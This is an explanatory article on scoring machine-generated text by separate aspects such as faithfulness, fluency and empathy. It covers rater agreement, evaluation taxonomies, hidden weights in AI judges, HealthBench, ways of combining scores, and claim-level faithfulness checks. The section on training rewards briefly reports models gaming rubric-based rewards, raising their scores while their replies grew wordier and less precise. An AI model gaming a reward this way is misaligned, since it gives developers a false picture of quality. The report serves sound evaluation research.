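# Evaluating Generated Text by Separate Aspects: Faithfulness, Fluency and Empathy

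## What it means to score generated text aspect by aspect

Natural language generation (NLG) is the production of text by machines, such as summaries, translations, weather forecasts, answers to questions and turns in a conversation. Researchers and companies evaluate this text to compare systems and to decide whether a system is fit for use. They can give each text one score for overall quality, or score separate properties, such as whether it is accurate and reads well.

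An invented case shows why many prefer separate scores. A pharmacy's chatbot answers customers from the leaflets packed with their medicines. According to the leaflet for one tablet, a patient who misses a dose should skip it and never take two together. A customer writes that they forgot last night's tablet and feel stupid about it. The chatbot replies, "Please don't be hard on yourself, almost everyone misses a tablet now and then. Just take two this morning and you'll be back on track."

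The reply is well written and warm, but it gives advice that the leaflet forbids. If raters have to give it a single score from 1 to 5, the score will depend on what they care about. An editor could fairly give it a 5, and a pharmacist would give it a 1. Their average of 3 would not accurately describe the English, the tone or the advice.

### Basic terms

An *aspect* is one property of a text that evaluators score separately. Papers also call it a dimension, a criterion or a trait. An *overall score* is a single number or preference meant to express the quality of the text as a whole.

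A *rubric* is a set of written instructions that defines what raters score, what they should look at and what each score means. Rubrics vary widely in detail. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) wrote several versions of one criterion, grammaticality. The simplest version contains only the question of whether the text is grammatical. A fuller one defines grammaticality as freedom from lexical and syntax errors, regardless of content, and another adds a description of every score from 5 (entirely correct) down to 1 (full of errors).

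The *source* is the document, data record or conversation that a generated text should draw on. *Faithfulness*, labelled consistency in some datasets, is the degree to which the source supports everything in the text. *Factuality* is truth about the world. The two usually go together, but a text can have one without the other when the source is wrong or incomplete. If a pharmacy's leaflet were out of date, a chatbot that repeated it would be faithful but give false advice. If the chatbot added a true remark about the drug's history that wasn't in the leaflet, the remark would be factual but not faithful.

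*Fluency* is how grammatical, natural and easy to read the sentences are, whatever their content. *Empathic communication* is wording that acknowledges and responds to a person's feelings and experience. Raters can identify it from the text, unlike felt empathy, so "Don't be hard on yourself" counts as empathic communication whether or not there is any feeling behind it.

### Human raters, automatic metrics and AI judges

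Human raters read texts and score them according to a guideline. An automatic metric is a program that computes a score. The best-known metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, count the word sequences that a text shares with a reference text, usually written by a person. An AI judge, usually called LLM-as-a-judge in papers, is a language model that scores texts, often with a written explanation. The distinction between metrics and AI judges is not sharp, because some metrics are also trained models.

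In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) traced the use of automatic metrics, AI judges and human evaluation in 3,334 papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Around 95% of papers used automatic metrics throughout the period. The share using AI judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%.

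Evaluators need different texts to score different aspects. *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI judge receives a football story, a summary of it and a definition of consistency. In the story, the midfielder Andros Townsend came on with seven minutes left, which restarted a row between him and Paul Merson. In the summary, Merson came on instead. The sentence is fluent, so an evaluator can find the mistake only by checking the story. The judge gave the summary 2 out of 5. An evaluator could score fluency from the summary alone, although Gao and colleagues note that many studies give the judge the source anyway.

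### Correlation and agreement

Evaluators also need evaluating, and two kinds of number do most of that work.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. Suppose Ana gives three summaries scores of 1, 2 and 3, and Ben gives the same summaries 3, 4 and 5. Their correlation is 1, though they never gave the same summary the same score. Researchers mostly use correlation to check a metric or an AI judge against human raters, since they expect a good one to give low scores to the texts that people score low.

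A correlation between a metric and human ratings applies only to the aspect that people rated. Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020), in *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, recall an earlier study of computer-written weather forecasts in which every metric correlated highly with human ratings of fluency, but none correlated with ratings of accuracy. Anyone who used those metrics to measure "quality" would not have learned whether the forecasts were accurate.

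A metric can also look good for an incidental reason. In *NLG Evaluation Metrics Beyond Correlation Analysis*, Ni'mah, Fang and colleagues (2023) found that BLEU distinguished between summarization systems unusually well on one news dataset, which mixed systems that copy sentences with systems that reword them. Raters happened to prefer the copying systems (3.85 against 2.5 on average), and BLEU is designed to score copied words higher.

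Agreement is stricter than correlation, since it asks whether raters gave the same answer. Simple percentages flatter raters, however, because some matches come from luck. Let Ana and Ben mark ten summaries as faithful or unfaithful. Each calls eight of them faithful. They both choose "faithful" for seven, both choose "unfaithful" for one, and split on the other two, so they match on 80%. But two people who picked "faithful" at random eight times in ten would match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the raters covered:

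kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same correction and also works with more than two raters and with graded scales. For both measures, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The correction often makes a large difference. When two annotators for Yang and colleagues recorded which criterion each metric in 50 papers was meant to measure, they agreed 77.6% of the time, but their kappa was 0.49.

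### Where the practice came from

Scoring by aspect is much older than language models. It began in machine translation, where a translation can read smoothly and still get the original wrong. The ALPAC committee's 1966 report, which led to cuts in American funding for machine translation, included an experiment in which raters scored the intelligibility of translated sentences separately from their fidelity to the Russian originals. In the early 1990s, raters in evaluations run by the US defense research agency DARPA similarly gave separate scores for fluency and adequacy, meaning how much of the original's content came through.

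Researchers began scoring other kinds of generated text this way later. *NLG Evaluation* (2026) describes the typical 1990 evaluation as a qualitative argument without numbers. At the field's main conference in 2000, which had 38 papers, researchers tried human ratings, metrics and tests of whether readers could complete a task, but no method was standard.

By 2005, assessors at DUC, a shared competition in summarization, were separately judging unnecessary repetition, the clarity of pronouns and names, and structure. SummEval, a widely used later dataset, has ratings for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Dialogue researchers added aspects that matter in conversation. In the datasets that Ni'mah and colleagues list, raters scored whether a chatbot's turn was natural and engaging, kept to the context, and used the knowledge the chatbot had.

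### One name, several meanings

As scoring by aspect spread, researchers did not settle on common names for the aspects. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, reviewed the 578 papers from NLG's specialist conferences between 2000 and 2019 and found 165 with a human evaluation. These contained 478 evaluations of single aspects, under 204 different names. The team then grouped the evaluations by what raters had actually assessed, based on the definitions, the questions put to raters and other evidence in each paper, and identified 71 distinct criteria.

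Papers that reported "fluency" had measured 15 different criteria or combinations of criteria, compared with 10 for "readability" and 8 for "coherence". Of the 478 evaluations, 279 came without a definition and 311 without the question that raters answered. In fifty cases the question mixed criteria, for example by asking how grammatical and readable a text was. A low score on such a question does not show which criterion was the problem.

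The figure of 71 is less certain than it looks. In a trial on ten papers, the five annotators who agreed best reached an alpha of only 0.25 on which criterion a paper had measured. The team revised its guidelines once more after that, but another team could easily have arrived at 60 or 90. Still, the papers' own definitions, some of which Belz, Mille and Howcroft collected, clearly show that terms are used inconsistently. Forrest and colleagues (2018) defined readability as "ease of reading", while Zang and Wan (2017) included fluency and coherence in it. Van de Cruys (2020) used coherence to mean that a poem was "thematically structured", Juraska and colleagues (2019) that a conversation was grammatical and fluent, and Barros and colleagues (2017) that a sentence had any meaning at all. Conversely, three research teams in 2020 used the names "faithfulness", "content similarity" and "content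 preservation" for what Belz, Mille and Howcroft classified as a single criterion.

Chatbot research has the same problem. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) counts more than 27 criteria in the field. Fluency was the second most common, but nearly half of its uses actually referred to grammaticality or naturalness.

Metrics are even vaguer, because papers often don't say which aspect they measure. Yang and colleagues had two annotators check 50 papers, which mentioned metrics 183 times. Both annotators found a stated criterion for only 21% of these mentions. Among the papers that did name an aspect for BLEU, one named coherence, another retention of content and a third relevance.

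### Judged against what?

If criterion names are unreliable, evaluators need another way to tell whether two studies measured the same thing. Belz, Mille and Howcroft proposed classifying each criterion by three properties.

- **Type of quality.** For *correctness* criteria one can state when a text is perfect, namely when it has no errors of the relevant kind; grammaticality is an example. For *goodness* criteria one can only tell better from worse. *Feature* criteria have no fixed good end. Humor may suit a story generator, but nobody wants it in a nursing report.
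- **Form or content.** A criterion may concern how a text is worded, what it means, or both together.
- **Frame of reference.** The evaluator may judge the text in its own right, relative to the input that the system received, or relative to something outside the system, such as real-world knowledge.

Three options for each property give 27 groups. The scheme separates the criterion from how a study collects its scores, so ease of reading is the same criterion whether a team measures it with a questionnaire or a stopwatch.

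The frame of reference is the most useful of these properties in practice because it determines what a rater needs to see. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for recording how researchers ran a study, includes a multiple-choice question about it.

The same group later turned the classification into a taxonomy called QCET. When Belz, Mille and colleagues presented its 2024 version in *QCET*, they noted that researchers were still using widely differing names and definitions. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) give the fullest account in *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design*, where they derive 114 criteria from surveys covering 933 evaluations. To decide whether two evaluations share a criterion, they ask what makes a system better in each one. For example, eight people in one test booked flights by talking to a computer,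 and 200 people in another used search engines. In both, a system was better if users finished sooner, so both measured task completion speed. QCET also adds a frame of reference for comparison with target outputs, which covers metrics like BLEU.

Applied to the pharmacy chatbot, the question of what to judge a text against separates the aspects as follows.

| Aspect | What the rater needs to see | The chatbot's reply |
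|---|---|---|
| Fluency | The reply alone | Good |
| Faithfulness | The reply and the leaflet | Bad: the leaflet forbids a double dose |
| Factuality | The reply and the best outside evidence about the medicine | Bad, if the leaflet is right |
| Empathic communication | The reply, the customer's message and a sense of what suits a person in that state | Good |

Judging fluency requires only the text. In QCET, fluency is how well a text flows, as distinct from its grammaticality and readability. A series of very short sentences with the same structure would be readable but not fluent. The everyday sense of "fluency" covers all three criteria, which partly explains why Howcroft and colleagues found 15 meanings for the word.

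Faithfulness is the correctness of a text's content relative to the input. QCET has no single entry for it, but has separate criteria for material that the input does not contain, inconsistency with the input, and omissions. The chatbot's advice is clearly inconsistent with the input. A summary that leaves out half of its source can still be faithful if the source supports everything that remains, but some researchers include coverage in their definition of faithfulness.

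Raters judge factuality against a standard outside both the text and the input, and QCET again distinguishes two kinds. To assess *factual truth*, raters have to find out what is true, if necessary by weighing sources that contradict each other. Belz, Mille and Thomson cite a study of sports reports in which participants searched the open web and found an average of 19 errors per text. To assess *relative factual accuracy*, raters accept one given source, such as a database or even a novel, as the whole truth.

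These labels are easy to confuse without context. Yang and colleagues had a language model sort 7,418 criterion names from the literature into QCET, and it put many uses of "factual consistency" under factual truth, although in summarization the phrase usually means agreement with the source document. The team acknowledges that the model was given only the names, so its counts for the two criteria are approximate.

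Empathy is the hardest aspect to place in the 2025 taxonomy, which has no criterion of that name but does have related ones. Appropriateness of content includes a study in which parents of premature babies rated whether computer-written medical reports took proper account of their emotional state. A separate criterion, effect on user emotion, covers changes in what readers feel, and in the study cited for it people rated their own emotions before and after reading. Such an effect differs from empathic communication, since a well-worded reply may leave its reader as upset as before.

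Yang and colleagues found enough papers that scored empathy to add a criterion for it, "Empathy / Emotional Appropriateness". They grouped it with the criteria that have an outside frame of reference and classified it as a feature, which means that more of it is not always better. That seems right, because a customer who only wants to know when the pharmacy closes does not need comforting.

Aspects that a taxonomy clearly separates can still receive closely correlated scores. Belz, Mille and Howcroft cite several studies in which ratings of seemingly unrelated criteria, such as readability and similarity of meaning, correlated at 0.93 to 0.99, even where researchers had collected the ratings separately to keep raters from conflating the criteria.

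## What a single overall score hides, and how to combine aspects openly

An overall score used on its own loses information about the text, depends on unstated weights, and doesn't show a developer what to repair. An evaluator might still reasonably choose one over separate aspect scores, since those can rise and fall together closely, and a single score costs less to collect and lets them rank systems at once.

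### Two summaries with opposite faults

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had experts score machine-written summaries of news articles on four aspects. One article was about a guard outside Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover while a tourist, David Meadwell, recorded the scene.

One of the summaries begins with Meadwell and continues "he lost his footing", so it sounds as if the tourist fell. Further on it reads "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover". The sentences are mostly good English, but they get the story wrong. Another summary keeps to the facts and stumbles over its words. In one sentence the guard drops his rifle twice, and in the next the incident is "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave these average scores, where consistency means faithfulness to the article:

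| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Manhole" summary | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| "Camera" summary | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

The manhole summary scored 3 points higher than the camera summary on fluency and 3 points lower on consistency. These differences cancel out in the means, which make both summaries appear middling and about equal in quality. The small gap between the means comes entirely from coherence and relevance, on which the camera summary scored 0.6 higher.

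This loss of information is typical. If raters give whole-number scores from 1 to 5 on four aspects, 68 combinations of scores have a mean of 3.5, so readers can't recover the original scores from the mean alone.

A system could even score well with worthless texts if raters respond mostly to the quality of the writing. In *Accuracy, Fluency, and Utility*, Ehud Reiter describes a simple way to generate a report on a sports match: find a human-written report of an earlier match with similar data, then change the names and perhaps the score. The result reads very well but describes events that did not happen in this match. Scoring accuracy alone is also easy to exploit, because a program that prints ten facts from the data through a fixed template is hard to beat.

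### Weights that nobody stated

An overall score depends on what the rater cares about, as with the editor and the pharmacist, but it does not record those priorities, so researchers have tried to reconstruct them.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined how errors affect the overall scores people give. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 texts from 1 to 5 according to whatever they thought important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models of the time. A separate group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how many points each kind took off the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. False statements lowered it much less, as did misrepresentations of the request, which the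 study classed as faithfulness errors.

Either the raters cared little about such errors or they overlooked them. They probably overlooked some, because when the researchers checked a sample of texts themselves in a further experiment, they found more factual and faithfulness errors than the crowdworkers had. Overall scores in that experiment also correlated at 0.68 with how assertive a text sounded. A confident falsehood could therefore score well, and a reader could not tell why from the score alone. The study provides little evidence about fluency or harmful content, because errors of those kinds occurred in under 1% of the texts.

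Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, looked for hidden weights that AI judges give to different criteria. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular benchmark with 500 questions. For each question, a judge compares a model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model, an early GPT-4, and picks one of five verdicts from much better to much worse. They rewrote the instructions so that the judge gave a verdict on each of five criteria before giving an overall verdict. The new instructions told the judge not to mix the criteria and did not make any criterion more important than another.

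The models under evaluation were mostly versions of Llama 3 8B with different training, along with several GPT models. Four judges took part: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Averaged over the four, the scores for each criterion correlated with the overall score as follows:

| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
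| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

In a second experiment, the team altered all the answers of the best Llama version in one way at a time and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer, for example by turning advice to normalize some data into advice not to, reduced Llama's score by 13%. Rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone reduced it by 96%, and shortening them as far as possible reduced it by 63%.

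A correlation doesn't show how much weight an aspect carried in the overall verdict, and a factor analysis of 12,000 GPT-4o judgments showed that the verdicts on correctness, completeness and style largely moved together. Judges may have given good marks for style to answers they already preferred for other reasons. The alterations also differed in size, since one changed fact leaves most of an answer intact while sarcasm affects every sentence. Even so, a single wrong fact can ruin an answer for its reader, as with the pharmacy chatbot's advice to take two tablets, and a loss of 13% understates that harm.

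All four judges are now old. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence, using a different design and 21 judges, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models. Each judge chose the better of two replies in 50,013 pairs, and separately compared the replies on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and detail. The team excluded two judges that were too sensitive to the order of the replies. When two of the remaining 19 chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one pair, about home workouts, the 19 judges split 8 to 11 over the better reply. All 19 rated the same reply more specific, and the 18 that answered consistently all rated the other one more insightful, so the judges apparently disagreed about which quality mattered more.

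The team then estimated each judge's weights from its choices. The estimates were stable across different parts of the data but differed considerably between judges. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Style may therefore not dominate every current judge as it did in 2024. But the weights are still hidden, and replacing one judge with another can change them without anyone noticing.

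Weights do not explain all of the disagreement. Judges that chose different winners agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, so some of them were wrong about the facts.

Presentation still seems to sway judges. In a small test in *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of texts with and without markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. They preferred the formatted version in 57% of their verdicts. Four of the five AI judges preferred it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did.

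### Finding out what to repair

An overall score also gives developers little help in deciding what to fix. Suppose two systems produced the summaries of the guard's fall, and each developer saw only an overall score of about 3.5. With separate scores, they would see that one system needs to check who did what in the article and the other needs to stop repeating words.

Reiter recommends measuring fluency, accuracy and usefulness separately for this reason, but considers an evaluation of usefulness alone acceptable, because a system works if its texts demonstrably help people make better decisions. This is a fair exception to the case against single scores, since such a study measures an outcome rather than a general impression. However, these studies are expensive, and if the text does not help, the researchers still have to find out why.

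### When a decision needs one number

A pharmacy that has to choose one chatbot can score each candidate on separate aspects and then combine the scores by a written rule. This addresses the main practical objection to separate scores, which is that a table of them may not show which chatbot to choose. Because the rule is written down, other people can dispute it or try a different one without collecting new scores.

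Suppose that two chatbots reply to the same customer, and that raters score the replies from 1 to 5. Reply A gets 5 for faithfulness, 3 for fluency and 2 for empathy. Reply B gets 2, 5 and 5. The choice depends on the rule:

| Rule | Reply A | Reply B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3.3 | 4.0 | B |
| Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | A |
| Faithfulness of at least 4 | Passes | Fails | A |
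| Pareto comparison | Better on faithfulness | Better on fluency and empathy | None |

#### Weighted sums

To calculate a *weighted sum*, an evaluator multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The weights themselves add up to 1. With weights of 0.6 for faithfulness and 0.2 for each of the others, the replies score:

A: 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.0

B: 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.2

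With these weights, one point of faithfulness counts as much as three points of fluency. Evaluators can also easily calculate how much the result depends on the weights. If fluency and empathy share the remaining weight equally, reply A wins whenever the weight on faithfulness is above about 0.45. For these two replies, people who disagree about whether that weight should be 0.5 or 0.7 would therefore still choose the same winner.

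A stated weight does not fully determine how much an aspect matters in practice. If every system scores between 4.8 and 5 for fluency, fluency will barely affect the ranking even with a large weight.

Equal weights are as much a choice as any others. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows how they can go wrong when a rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria. In one example, the correct answer that the capital of France is Paris scores lower than a wrong answer, because the wrong one has a heading and a friendly closing. In another, a reply gets credit three times for the same recommendation because three criteria overlap.

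To address this, they have a language model compare the criteria two at a time and pick the one that matters more for the question at hand. The model makes each comparison in both orders, and a preference counts only if it is the same both times. They then treat the more important criterion in each pair as worth a fixed multiple of the other, and calculate the weights that best fit all the comparisons.

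For the pharmacy, suppose that faithfulness beats fluency and empathy, that those two tie, and that the multiple is 3. The comparisons form a matrix, in which each entry is the importance of the row's aspect divided by that of the column's:

| | Faithfulness | Fluency | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Fluency | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Empathy | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, scaled to add up to 1. Here they are exactly 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, because these weights have the ratios in the table. Comparisons can contradict each other, as when A is rated above B, B above C and C above A. No weights fit all three, so the method has the model redo its comparisons when they are too inconsistent, and the eigenvector then provides a compromise.

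On six sets of reply pairs with known preferences, scoring with these weights identified the preferred reply more often than scoring with equal weights, but only by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Asking a model for all the weights at once did worse than equal weights on two of the six sets. Yang, Pan and colleagues also warn that in fields like healthcare the model may lack the knowledge needed to identify which criteria matter.

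Another option is to learn the weights from past decisions. Cao and colleagues left their judges' attribute comparisons unchanged and fitted new weights to the reference choices in each dataset. Average agreement with those choices on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Without one dataset that had unusually clear differences in style, the average gain was 4.0 percentage points.

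Learned weights also reflect the priorities of whoever made the earlier choices. Longer replies tended to win in one of the datasets and lose in another. If past raters paid too little attention to false statements, as those in the study by Hosking and colleagues seem to have done, the fitted weights will penalize such statements too little. But the weights are visible, so someone can correct them.

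#### Minimum thresholds

In a weighted sum, a high score on one aspect can make up for a low score on another. That is wrong for some uses, since a kind tone doesn't make up for advice to take a double dose. A *minimum threshold* prevents this. If the pharmacy requires at least 4 for faithfulness, reply B fails regardless of its other scores.

Thresholds are easy to explain but abrupt. If the threshold is 4.0, a reply with an average of 3.9 fails and one with 4.0 passes, although a second group of raters might have reversed the two. A threshold also doesn't rank the replies that pass. An evaluator would probably use thresholds for the aspects where failure is unacceptable, and a weighted sum to choose among the replies that pass.

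#### Pareto comparisons

A *Pareto comparison* needs no weights. One text dominates another if it is at least as good on every aspect and better on at least one. Neither reply A nor reply B dominates the other, but A would dominate a reply C with scores of 4, 3 and 2. C would rank below A under any positive weights, so the pharmacy could discard it without discussing priorities.

Dominance quickly becomes rare as aspects are added. If scores were independent and never tied, one of two texts would dominate the other in 1 of 4 cases with three aspects and 1 of 16 with five. Real scores usually correlate positively, which makes dominance more common than that.

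A Pareto comparison is still useful as a check on a single number. Feuer and colleagues further trained a model with each of five methods of preference optimization, which teach a model from pairs of better and worse answers. On Arena-Hard-Auto, where an AI judge gives an overall verdict, the score rose from 4.4 to between 10.6 and 15.7, depending on the method. They also measured instruction following, world knowledge and safety with tests that have known answers, and no method improved on the original model in all three. ORPO raised the first two slightly but lowered safety from 47.9 to 43.1, and RDPO scored lower on all three. Some of these differences were within the margin of error, but none was an improvement comparable to the rise in the judge's score.

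### A total and its parts: HealthBench

HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, reports both a total and separate results. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes its 5,000 health conversations, each with its own list of criteria written by physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. A judge decides which criteria the reply meets and adds up their points. The score is this sum divided by the highest possible number of points, and negative scores count as 0.

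In one example, a user asks about a patient with hemophilia whose joint is bleeding and whose blood pressure keeps falling despite treatment. The chatbot's reply did not include advice to call for emergency help.

| Criterion | Points available | Met? | Points received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
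| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Gives specific doses for replacing the clotting factor | +8 | No | 0 |

The reply receives −3 out of a possible 25 points, so it scores 0. If it had opened with advice to call for help, it would have received 17 points and scored 0.68. The physicians evidently considered that advice more important than the rest of the treatment advice, and anyone who reads the criteria can see this weighting and disagree with it.

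HealthBench also assigns each criterion to one of five aspects, which it calls axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. Developers can use the results for each axis to find what to fix. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) reports that LLM-jp-3.1, a Japanese model, generally understood the questions but scored −0.223 on completeness, which means that penalties outweighed the points it earned. When a user with sickle cell anemia asked about pain relief, the model correctly suggested common painkillers but didn't explain how to recognize a pain crisis.

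The axes can also reveal losses that a higher total conceals. *MedPsy* (2026) presents small medical models that developers built by training existing Qwen3 models further. On the 1,000 hardest HealthBench conversations, the larger model compares with its starting point as follows, in percent:

| | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | MedPsy-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 42.0 | 58.0 |
| Accuracy | 54.8 | 63.5 |
| Completeness | 44.4 | 64.1 |
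| Context awareness | 25.4 | 50.7 |
| Instruction following | 58.5 | 53.4 |
| Communication quality | 74.6 | 71.3 |

MedPsy-4B's total was 16 points higher than the original model's, but its instruction following and communication quality were worse. For most medical uses this is likely a good trade, but a company that needs replies in a strict format might prefer the original model. The total also gives more weight to axes with more criteria or with criteria worth more points. A plain average of the five axes would reduce MedPsy-4B's lead from 16 points to about 9.

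An AI judge can give wrong verdicts even when the weights are published. In *MedPsy*, one model scored 77, 71 or 58 on the full benchmark depending on which of three AI judges applied the same criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge more directly, using a language model to write one reply that met each of a set of HealthBench criteria and one that violated it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, changed its verdict correctly in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. This is a small, older model, and some of the replies may not have been clear cases, so the figure doesn't apply to stronger judges. The result still shows that evaluators should check a judge on each kind of criterion before adding up the points it awards.

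### When the scores become training rewards

Developers also use aspect scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies, a judge scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The combined score is then called the *reward*. Combining aspects poorly does more damage here than in an evaluation, because the model learns to produce whatever scores well.

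*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that under a weighted sum, a reply that fails a critical criterion can make up the lost reward by satisfying easier ones. Better weights seem to help. When Yang, Pan and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5 model with their weights, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 16.7% to 23.5%, compared with 19.1% for equal weights. But AlpacaEval relies on an AI judge's overall preference, so the gain may partly reflect hidden weights like those discussed above.

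Some developers add thresholds to the reward. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the weighted score by 0 if a reply breaks any hard constraint. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to 0 if a reply fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Such rules remove the incentive to offset a serious fault with strengths elsewhere, but they can slow learning at the start. If nearly every reply fails, nearly every reward is 0, so the rewards don't show which failures were closer to acceptable.

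Thresholds do not help with qualities that the rubric leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models whose rubric scores rose during training while their replies became less factually precise, less relevant and wordier. Stronger judges did not solve the problem, because they were correctly applying criteria that rewarded coverage. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that quality on tasks unlike those in training first rose and then declined as training continued. As a remedy, it proposes scoring a random selection of the criteria each time.

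Overall judgments helped detect the problem in the study of reward hacking. Strong judges preferred the trained model's replies when they used the rubric, but preferred the other model's replies when they judged them as a whole without it. A developer who trains on aspect scores therefore has good reason to also collect overall judgments and keep them out of the reward.

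## Faithfulness: checking the text against its source

To score faithfulness, a rater has to compare everything in a text with its source. Raters can easily overlook one wrong detail among many right ones, so evaluators often split the text into claims and check each one against the relevant part of the source. They then label each claim and combine the labels into a score.

### A worked example

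Suppose a program writes restaurant descriptions from database records. The record for a restaurant called Aldo's lists the food as Italian, the price as cheap, the area as riverside, and family-friendly as no. The program writes, "Aldo's is a cheap, family-friendly Italian restaurant with an award-winning terrace."

| Claim | Relevant part of the record | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Aldo's is cheap | Price: cheap | Supported |
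| Aldo's is family-friendly | Family-friendly: no | Contradicted |
| Aldo's serves Italian food | Food: Italian | Supported |
| Aldo's has an award-winning terrace | None | Unsupported |

The record supports two of the four claims, or 50%. This share is the text's *precision*. An evaluator can also start from the record and count how many of its fields the text conveys correctly. The text gets food and price right, gets family-friendliness wrong and leaves out the area, so its *coverage* (also called recall) is also two of four, or 50%.

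The two figures are equal only by coincidence. Removing the terrace would raise precision to 67% and leave coverage at 50%. Adding "by the river" to the original sentence would raise precision to 60% and coverage to 75%.

### What counts as a claim, and as support

The result depends on how the evaluator splits the text. "An award-winning terrace" could count as two claims, that Aldo's has a terrace and that the terrace has won an award. Precision would then be two out of five, or 40%, for the same sentence. Scores from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both studies split texts the same way.

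Evaluators also need a rule for what counts as support, and current AI judges follow different ones. In *RankJudge* (2026), the judge is prompted to accept paraphrases and reasonable inferences from several statements, and to skip small talk and most claims that something is absent, because a source can seldom confirm or refute them. In *WinSyn* (2026), the judge also has to mark common knowledge as supported.

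Reiter likewise allows general world knowledge, but not specific facts that are missing from the data. If a basketball report has a team playing at home and the data don't give the location, he counts that as an error even if the team really was at home.

That line is often hard to find. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, tried to fix it with logical definitions. A sentence is supported if the document implies it. The other main labels are as follows:

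| Label | Definition | Example from a news summary |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicting | The document implies that the sentence is false | Conor McGregor is defending a title for the eighth time (in the article, his opponent is) |
| Fabricated | The document neither implies nor contradicts the sentence, and outside knowledge doesn't fill the gap | A golfer tied a record with his two holes-in-one (the record was for all players on one day) |
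| Out-dependent | The document implies the sentence only together with outside knowledge | Jack Nicklaus won the Masters six times (the article mentions only green jackets, which Masters winners receive) |
| Ambiguous | Different readings of the sentence get different labels | A factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007" (the date may belong to the protests or to the move) |

Two graduate students applied these labels to 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries, mostly written by language models from 2024 and 2025. They found that 74% of the sentences were supported, 15% contradicted the source or were fabricated, and 9% were out-dependent. The share of sentences counted as faithful would therefore be 83% if the rubric allows outside knowledge and 74% if it doesn't, a gap larger than many differences between competing models.

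### From labels to a score

The simplest score is the share of claims that the source supports. *WinSyn* gives half a point for a partly supported claim. Other evaluators judge the whole text unfaithful if any claim is unsupported.

These rules can give different impressions of the same system. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested systems that answer questions about long past conversations, and found that the conversations supported between 89.6% and 93.3% of the claims in the systems' answers. But if each claim has a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others, only 59% of answers with five claims would have every claim supported.

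The share of supported claims is useful for tracking whether a system is improving. The strict rule is better for the pharmacy chatbot, because a reply with nine supported claims and unsupported advice to take a double dose would score 90% under the lenient rule.

### Should omissions count?

The description of Aldo's leaves out the area, and rubrics need to specify whether such an omission lowers the faithfulness score. Without that rule, one rater could give the shorter text "Aldo's is a cheap Italian restaurant" 5 out of 5 because the record supports all of it, while another gives it 3 because half the record is missing. Both have read the text correctly, but the second rater is also scoring completeness.

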